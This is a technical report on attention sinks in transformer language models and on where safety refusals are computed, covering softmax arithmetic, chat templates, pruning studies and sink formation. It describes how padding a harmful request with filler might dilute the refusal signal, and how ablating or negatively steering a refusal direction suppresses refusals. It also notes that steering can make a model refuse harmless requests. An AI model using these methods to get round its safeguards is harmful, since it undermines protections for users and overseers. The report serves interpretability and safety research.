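# Attention sinks and where refusal is computed in transformer language models

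## Background: attention, the residual stream and refusal

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests and to refuse some of them. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing probabilities for each token from the text before it. Whether it refuses therefore depends on what it has computed by the time the reply begins. If a user asks for help with a crime, the evidence of harm is somewhere in the prompt, perhaps in a single word and perhaps a thousand words back. The model has to detect that evidence and carry the information forward to the start of its reply.

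Attention is the part of the network that carries information between words. In many models, most attention goes to an attention sink, a position that draws a disproportionate share of attention from many other positions. The sink is often the nearly meaningless marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the effect. A user can also surround a harmful request with filler, such as padding or unrelated prose. Sinks and filler both compete with the harmful words for attention, but whether they weaken refusal depends on how the network moves information around.

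### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all chat models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in *Speech and Language Processing*.

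The vector at each position keeps its length all the way up the stack, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both kinds of component take the current vector as input and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the state after layer l as

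hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (attention outputₖ + MLP outputₖ), with k running from 1 to l,

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later one adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The vector at the last position of the prompt thus fixes the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

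The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component uses it. The omission is harmless for most purposes, because one can fold the step into neighbouring matrices, apart from a scaling factor. But because of the rescaling, the effect of a given addition depends on how large the rest of the vector is.

An MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

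MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

In the original transformer, the vector had 512 numbers and the middle step expanded it to 2,048. The model runs this calculation separately at every position, whereas attention heads use information from the current position and all earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds this difference into a formal account of the architecture. A harmful word can therefore influence the start of the reply only through attention heads. This may happen in several stages, with one head moving information from the harmful word to the end of the request and a head in a later layer moving it on from there.

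### How an attention head weighs tokens

A head uses three learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every available position j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

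αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

The head's result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

A final matrix converts this result to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds it in. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each using value vectors of 64 numbers, so a single head moves only a small part of what a position holds.

Suppose a head is updating the third of three tokens. The query and key vectors have 4 components each, and the dot products of the third token's query with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

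| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 2) | (0.24, 0.49) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |

The head's result is the sum of the last column, (0.31, 0.58). Token 1 gets two thirds of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the result, because its value vector is close to zero. Most of the result comes from token 2, which gets a quarter of the attention. Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that which tokens a head attends to is separable from what information it moves from them. Attention weights alone are therefore a poor guide to how much each token influences the result.

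The weights trade off against one another, though. If the score of token 1 rises from 2 to 4, the weight on token 2 drops from 0.24 to 0.05, even though nothing about token 2 has changed. Adding ten tokens with a score of 0 instead lowers it to 0.13. This arithmetic is the basis for the worry about dilution, in which harmful content receives a smaller share of attention as other tokens are added to the sequence.

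The effect of dilution depends on the scores. If token 2 had a score of 6 instead of 1, the same ten tokens would lower its weight only from 0.98 to 0.96. If a head gives harmful words a high enough score, filler lowers their weight very little, and a real model has many heads in many layers. The formula shows that dilution is possible, but not how large it is in a trained model.

### The causal mask and the chat template

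Chat models generate text from left to right, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and its vector is the same whatever text follows.

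The mask also determines which positions can hold information about a whole request. A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with fixed markers that show who is speaking. The pattern of these markers is called the chat template. The table shows a simple template around a four-word request, with each word and marker treated as a single token, though real systems often split them further.

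| Position | Token | Positions it can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that begins the sequence | 1 |
| 2 | marker that opens the user's turn | 1–2 |
| 3 | "Write" | 1–3 |
| 4 | "a" | 1–4 |
| 5 | "phishing" | 1–5 |
| 6 | "email" | 1–6 |
| 7 | marker that closes the user's turn | 1–7 |
| 8 | marker that opens the model's reply | 1–8 |

Positions 1 to 4 hold the same vectors as they would if the user had asked for a birthday card. Position 5 is the first that can hold information about anything suspicious. Positions 7 and 8 carry template tokens, which are identical in every conversation, so any information they hold about phishing must have arrived through attention. The model uses the vector at position 8 to predict the first token of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore concentrated on the template tokens after the request in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated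 by a Single Direction*, to see how the model forms its response.

The position of the filler also matters. Filler after "email" cannot change the vector at "phishing", but it can compete with that vector for attention when later positions attend to the request. Filler at the front can both change the vector and compete with it.

Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but mark speakers differently. The guide warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the reply is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Models come to depend on template tokens during training, even though these tokens have little meaning as language.

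### Safety training and what a refusal looks like

A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this objective alone limits what one can expect from the model, which may also give unsafe medical advice or abuse its users. Their textbook chapter *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning* describes the usual remedy. Developers include safety examples in instruction tuning, where the model learns from sample requests and replies, then use preference alignment to push it towards replies that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference alignment, a separate model learns to score candidate replies, and those scores guide the training.

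Both stages adjust the same matrices the model uses for everything it does, without adding a special component for refusal. Nobody chooses which heads, layers or positions will compute refusal, so researchers have to find that out after training.

Refusals tend to be formulaic. When Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B Instruct for a defamatory article about a US president, the reply began "I cannot create content that defames". They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This test is quick but crude, since it does not check whether the rest of the reply is harmful or even coherent. They therefore also used a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, to classify each reply. The two measures can give different results. For example, a nonsensical reply to a padded prompt is not a refusal, but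 it is not harmful either.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, most often because they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found partly separate internal directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. Strengthening either direction shifted the model's stated reason for refusing to match. This report is about safety-based refusals.

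### Reading and changing a direction

To find refusal in a model's vectors of several thousand numbers, researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. The individual numbers are of little use because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. A common way to find a direction is to average the vectors from one set of prompts, average those from a contrasting set, and subtract one average from the other.

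Let r be such a direction, scaled to length 1, and x a residual-stream vector. Projection measures how much of r is present in x, through the dot product r · x. Ablation removes that amount:

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

Steering adds a chosen amount c:

x′ = x + c r.

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on r is zero. Steering with c = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and every position so that the direction could never reappear. They also steered at every position, but at only one layer. A refusal direction is one whose presence makes a chat model more likely to refuse. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along it with a positive c makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and a negative c suppresses refusals of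 harmful ones.

The three operations support different conclusions. If a projection separates harmful from harmless prompts, the information is present, but later layers may not use it. If ablating a direction stops a behaviour, the model was relying on that direction, at least under the test conditions. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, the direction can cause it. Barez and colleagues caution against reading more into such results. An intervention may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, and a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another. Even when a direction works, the model may have other representations of refusal that nobody has found.

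Comparisons between models can also be hard to interpret. If a refusal direction from one stage of training fails to steer a model from a later stage, the later model may no longer respond to steering along any single direction, or its refusal direction may merely have rotated. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a refusal direction from one stage to steer models from later stages, and in most cases it still worked.

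These tools make it possible to test the worry about sinks and filler. To find out whether filler dilutes the safety signal, an experimenter can pad a harmful request, track the projection at the template tokens, and count the refusals. Both measurements are necessary, because the projection might fall by half without changing any reply. A second question is where safety training is located in a model, meaning in which layers, at which token positions, and in how much of the weights. If refusal depends on a few directions at a few positions, it may be easy to break, which raises the practical question of what changes to architecture or training would make it more robust.

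## How attention sinks form and let a head do nothing

A head that responds to apostrophes has nothing useful to add when there is no apostrophe, but its softmax weights must still sum to 1. Spreading them evenly does not solve this. In the three-token example from the previous section, equal weights of one third would give (0.37, 1.00), which is larger than the head's original result of (0.31, 0.58). Putting a weight of 0.98 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the other two gives only (0.11, 0.03), because the first token's value vector is close to zero. A head can therefore perform a no-op, adding almost nothing to the residual stream, by concentrating its attention on a position with a small value vector.

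This is common in trained models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a first-token sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one, and 91% still do when the input is random tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised the threshold to 80% and still found sinks in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B version.

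### From first token to sink

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens next in the Llama and Qwen model families. In Llama 2 7B, the early attention layers turn the first token's vector towards a particular direction s, and the MLP in the second layer then amplifies it. MLPs in these models multiply two linear projections of the input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For a handful of the vector's components,

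MLP(x)ₖ ≈ λ (s · x)²,

where x is the normalised input and λ is unusually large. Few other tokens point along s, so few others are amplified. The result is a massive activation, meaning a few components with values that can reach the thousands. These values stay in the residual stream until an MLP near the top of the network adds roughly their negative.

The identity of the first token hardly matters. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed at the start. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in the same way at later positions, because in some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

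Layer normalisation then turns this huge vector into a nearly constant one. The common version divides a vector by its length and multiplies by the square root of the number of components. For example, it turns (3000, 1, −2, 1) and (2500, −3, 1, 2) into about (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.001) and (2, −0.002, 0.001, 0.002), which are almost identical. Since a head computes keys from the normalised vector, the first token has nearly the same key in every prompt, and training can align the head's queries with that key.

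That alignment produces the high score. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than other keys, but its angle to most queries is small enough to make up for the shorter length. Suppose a query has length 10, the sink's key has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and an ordinary key has length 6 and a cosine of 0.1. The dot products are 18 and 6. If the vectors have four components, attention divides these by 2, the square root of four, to give scores of 9 and 3. After the softmax, the sink gets about 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, or about 80% of the attention if there are a hundred ordinary tokens.

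The first token's value vector is also much shorter than the others, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. Some sinks, however, have ordinary-sized value vectors and carry content. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) explains the small value vector by a feedback loop during training. If a head's output would only make predictions worse, training shifts its attention towards the token with the smallest value vector. Once many positions attend to that token, its value vector is added to the head's output at almost every position, so training shrinks it further.

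They derived this loop in a toy task. A one-layer transformer read sequences of characters and usually had to predict the next one from the current one alone, which its MLP could do. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), it had to copy the character before the trigger, which required its attention head. The head learned to attend to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. In a simplified version of the model, if the start token's value vector is small and constant, its attention score grows as about ½ log t, where t is training time. If the score is instead fixed and large, the value vector shrinks. The open model OLMo 7B showed a similar pattern during pretraining. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose to between 90% and 100%, while their value vectors became much smaller than those of other tokens.

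Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B the first token's vector length and the attention it receives jump at the same layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from the massive activation rather than from softmax, although its intervention on the activation only weakened the sink.

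Training experiments count against the claim that sinks require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch and added an extra normalisation step after each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced normalisation with a bounded function applied to each component separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the share of sink heads rose to 61%. GPT-2 forms its sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced it to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's treatment of position information, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. Massive activations thus seem to be how current models usually form sinks, but sinks also form in models trained without them.

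### What makes sinks appear in pretraining

If sinks can form by several routes, the explanation probably lies in the conditions of training. Sinks seem to result from successful training rather than from a defect in it. Gu and colleagues varied the training conditions of small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, each trained by default on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew stronger, reaching 18% of heads by the end. They were weaker with a low learning rate and disappeared when the training data was cut far enough. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the share of sink heads to 41% at a moderately high setting, but at extreme settings the model learned poorly and the sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern at 7 billion parameters. Badly chosen training settings generally reduced the share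 of sink heads, and doubling the training data raised it from 46% to 63%.

The sink's position depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same token second or third in every training sequence, the sink moved to that position. Sinks formed regardless of how the model encoded position, even in a model with no explicit position information.

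Gu and colleagues ran two experiments that test what the sink is for. In the first, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, so that attention to it contributed nothing. The first token was no longer a sink at all. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) was essentially unchanged, at 3.72 against 3.73. In the second, they fixed the extra key's value vector at larger and larger sizes. At the largest size in one series, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key as a sink and 26% had gone back to the first token. Attention went to the extra key only as long as attending to it had almost no effect on the head's output.

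The second experiment changed softmax itself. A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. The table shows the results for the small models. Where the weights did not sum to 1, Gu and colleagues rescaled them afterwards to compute the sink measure.

| Attention function | Must weights sum to 1? | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
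|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models give the most informative comparison, because they differ only in normalisation and sinks return when it is added. At 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid without normalisation lowered the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The sigmoid model also had no massive activations. Gu and colleagues did not test larger models, and they conclude only that sinks stem at least partly from normalisation.

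### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the network as a whole by slowing what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer replaces part of each position's information with a weighted average of information from other positions. Repeated averaging makes the positions' vectors more alike, and in a deep network or a long text they could become too similar for later layers to tell apart.

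Their argument rests on a bound for how much a small change to token i can alter the final vector at position j:

‖∂vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ × Σ over paths (ᾱ⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × ᾱ⁽¹⁾).

Here L is the number of layers and C limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. A path runs from i to j through one position per layer. Each ᾱ sums the heads' attention weights for one step of the path, plus a term for the residual stream when the path stays at the same position. Attention that goes to a sink is unavailable for these paths. If a sink takes 80% of the weight at both steps of a two-step path and the other weights shrink in proportion, that path contributes only 4% of what it otherwise would.

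This is an upper limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not establish how much a real model responds to a change. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 7B by making small edits to a prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best". With the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in place, the edits had a limited effect on other positions. Without it, their effect spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. However, removing the token probably does more than increase mixing, because a model that has always seen a BOS token in training may behave oddly without one.

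The account also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models of about 120 million parameters trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and many in those trained on longer sequences, with similar losses throughout. This fits their account, but the simpler no-op explanation predicts the same result, because longer sequences also contain more irrelevant tokens for each head to ignore. The evidence on size is mixed. Sinks become more common from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, but Gu and colleagues, using their looser threshold, saw a clear trend with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

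According to the over-mixing account, sinks limit how far any one token can influence the others, so they might also limit a harmful word's influence on whether the model refuses. This depends on whether the heads that carry the word's information are attending to the sink at that moment.

### Dormant heads

Some heads attend to the sink most of the time but respond sharply to a particular input. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In the sequence they plotted, BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe, when it adds a lot.

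Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that responds to a kind of text rather than a single character. Head 25 in layer 16 attends to various tokens in GitHub code, but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia prose. To check that this pattern reflected the head's contribution, they set its output to zero. The model's predictions became significantly worse on code and hardly changed on prose, so the head counts as active on code and dormant on prose.

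This head would have seemed useless to anyone who examined it only on Wikipedia. A head that responds to signs of harm could be misjudged in the same way, since it might be dormant on nearly all ordinary text. Neither study looked at harmful requests, so this is only a possibility. But high average attention to the sink does not show that a head will miss the input it responds to.

### When softmax makes a sink unavoidable

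These observations leave open whether a sink is merely a convenient solution or the only one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one simple task there is no alternative. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position j. Three components of each vector mark whether the token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining components hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

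yⱼ = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1), and yᵢ = 0 for every i ≠ j.

The first theorem shows that as the worst-case error of a model with a single layer of softmax attention approaches zero, almost all attention at non-trigger positions must go to BOS. More precisely, for any small ε and δ, if the error is low enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position.

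The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model with tiny error often gives a substantial share of attention to ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions. Its output there must still be nearly zero. Because the content is random, the tokens' contributions won't reliably cancel out, so the value matrix must map a sizeable set of ordinary tokens to almost zero. This contradicts what the task requires at the trigger, where the same value matrix must preserve the content of those tokens.

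Ran-Milo demonstrates the conflict with two short sequences, (BOS, z, t) and (BOS, z′, t), where t is the trigger and z and z′ are two shrunken tokens that differ in one component. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half of z − z′. Because the value matrix has erased z and z′, the model's two outputs can differ only along the trigger's own value vector. That single direction cannot match the required difference for every choice of component, so the error cannot be tiny after all. Attending to BOS avoids the problem, because BOS can have a value vector of zero while the ordinary tokens keep theirs.

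ReLU attention escapes because it lets all the weights be zero at once. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In Ran-Milo's version, the weight is

αᵢⱼ = ReLU(score) / (i − 1)

for every position after the first. One can choose the query and key matrices so that the score is 1 when the current token is the trigger and the other token is not BOS, and 0 in all other cases. At the trigger, the weights then produce exactly the required average. Everywhere else, every weight is zero and so is the output, with no attention to BOS. Gated attention, which can scale a head's output down to zero, gives a model another way to switch a head off.

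Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. On sequences of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no attention there. Ran-Milo also notes that the proof extends to any attention function whose weights always sum to more than some fixed positive minimum, if adding a token never increases another token's weight. Normalised sigmoid attention meets both conditions, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks returned in their experiment.

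Ran-Milo proved the theorem only for a synthetic task and for a model with one head per layer and no MLPs. A real layer has several heads, which could in principle cancel one another's output. The result for models with several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, and it doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention while others had strong sinks. No one knows whether detecting a harmful request has the structure of the synthetic task.

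The theorem shows that a strong sink can occur alongside reliable detection. A model that solves the task nearly perfectly has the strongest possible sink away from the trigger and a full response at the trigger. The theorem covers only sequences of a fixed length, so it does not establish whether extra text would weaken the response.

### How many heads are mostly idle

If heads with strong sinks do nothing, removing them should barely affect accuracy. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and permanently set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. They measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing.

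| Model | Pruning ratio, multiple choice | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after (ratio 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The pruning ratio appears to be a share of parameters and is not a share of heads, since Sok and colleagues equate 12.5% of Gemma 3 4B with either 4 complete layers or 23 of its 34 attention layers.

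Multiple-choice scores held up well, but Qwen3 4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K. Pruning at 25% also raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 20.6. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. One possible reason is that Sok and colleagues chose which heads to prune by their behaviour on MMLU. A head that is dormant on exam questions may be active in a long calculation, just as the head in Llama 2 7B was dormant on prose and active on code.

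*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing which heads to switch off separately for each input. Across 14 models, an average of 12% of heads could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output relative to others in its layer was usually the best guide to which heads to zero. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token found fewer than 5%. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B, attention to the first token found 1.5% of heads, compared with 19.5% for relative output size.

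These figures are far below the share of heads with sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads give BOS more than 80% of their attention on average, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 9% of its heads by that criterion and 17% by output size. A head that sends 80% of its attention to a sink still has 20% for other tokens, and a head with a high average can be fully active at a few positions. Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of heads are idle on a given input in many of these models, judging by multiple-choice accuracy. None of the pruning experiments measured refusal.

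Later training seems to leave this arrangement largely intact. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared OLMo 2 7B after each stage of fine-tuning and found almost no change in the distribution of their head scores. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of heads in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Safety training therefore does not need to change the number of dormant heads, though a few individual heads could change while the total stays similar.

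Removing the sink token harms a model far more than removing heads that attend to it. Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with BOS always as the first token, then tested it without BOS. The share of sink heads fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, raising perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without a fixed BOS token used whatever token came first as its sink and had almost the same loss with or without BOS at test time.

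This difference makes sense because zeroing a dormant head removes an addition that was already close to nothing, while deleting the token that all such heads rely on sends their attention to ordinary tokens, and each head then adds content it had learned to leave out. Developers met the same problem when they tried to save memory by letting a model attend only to recent text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out of memory, and that keeping four of them brings it back to normal.

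## When a sink carries information and when it cannot

Many positions attend to a sink, so information held there could reach most of the text. A sink's position determines whether it can hold information about a request. BOS comes before the request, so the causal mask keeps its vector the same in every prompt.

To see what later positions can get from BOS, split a head's result at position i into two parts:

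headᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, with j running from 2 to i.

The first part is always a multiple of the same value vector v₁, so a BOS sink cannot carry information about whether a request is harmful. The weight αᵢ₁ can change with the prompt, and a head might attend to BOS less when the prompt contains something suspicious. But the head computes that weight from the query at position i and the keys of the available tokens, so the evidence of harm must already be at a position other than BOS. The same limit applies to every token before the request, including the opening template tokens and any standing developer instructions.

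In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let BOS attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, while every other token kept its usual mask. At the best layer, they could identify which of 500 inputs a BOS vector came from 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. In the unmodified models, the BOS vector hardly varied between inputs. The change also made BOS a weaker sink, reducing the attention it received by 2 to 52 percentage points depending on the model.

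Whether a sink can carry information may depend on the layer. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed the mask for sinks in a model that handles video, audio and text, but only from the layer where sinks first appear. The sinks stayed almost the same, possibly because a massive activation, once present, outweighs whatever attention adds to it.

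### Sinks that come after the request

A sink at a template token after the request can carry information about the request, and sinks do form late in the text. In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens that received more than five times the average attention in Llama 2 7B Chat. BOS accounted for 48% of them, full stops for 29% and line breaks for 19%. When they moved attention from the later sinks to other tokens, one head at a time, accuracy on MMLU rose in more than three quarters of cases. These sinks may often take attention away from useful content.

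A token's type does not determine whether it becomes a sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that at layer 2 of Mistral 7B, the vectors for BOS and the first line break are hundreds of times longer than the median token's, while those for later line breaks are of ordinary length.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, proposed that later sinks tag the tokens that attend to them. They illustrate this with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s), where s is large. For the sequence 3, 5, separator, 1, 2, the first layer gives approximately these results:

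| Token | Starting vector | Attends mostly to | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | itself | (3, 0) |
| 5 | (5, −1) | itself | (5, 0) |
| separator | (0, −s) | itself | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | separator | (1, s − 1) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | separator | (2, s − 1) |

The second layer attends equally to the tokens with a large second component and ignores the rest, which gives the correct answer of 1.5. The separator has the same value vector in every sequence, but the tokens that attend to it gain a mark showing they come after it. A sink with fixed content can therefore help convey information that varies, because the attention pattern varies.

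In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This evidence is mostly visual and does not establish that later layers use the tags. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op explanation is right for the first-token sink and that tagging describes the later sinks.

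### Telling a no-op from a broadcast

An attention map doesn't show whether a sink does nothing (a no-op sink) or passes information on (a broadcast sink). *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements to tell them apart. Unlike a no-op sink, a broadcast sink has an ordinary-sized value vector and adds the same content to every position that attends to it.

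One is the length of the sink's value vector v. Suppose a set of positions gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, the head's output at those positions has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution, so

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

A head that attends almost entirely to one token can produce a no-op only if that token's value vector is short. For example, if the sink receives 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 10, and the head's output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.63.

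The other measurement is the rank of the update, roughly the number of independent directions in what the head adds across all positions. If three positions give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 of their attention to a sink with value vector (2, 1), they receive about (1.6, 0.8), (1.8, 0.9) and (1.9, 0.95). These are all multiples of one vector, so the rank is close to 1. An ordinary-sized value vector and a rank near 1 together indicate a broadcast.

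Fesser and colleagues tested these ideas by training small models on sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a head had to add nothing at some positions and make a large change at others. The positions that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated first token, while the others gave it 1.2%. That token's value vector was about 1/125 of the average length. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to pick out one token by its content and add a transformed copy of it to every position. The chosen token became the sink, wherever it was in the sequence.

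They then altered each sink and measured the change in error:

| Change to the sink | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Insert the sink's value vector from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Insert an ordinary value vector from another sequence | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Remove all attention to it | 0.14 | 2.27 |

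The no-op sink's value vector could be set to zero without any loss, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector caused large errors. Attention to this sink was harmless only because its original value vector added almost nothing to the output.

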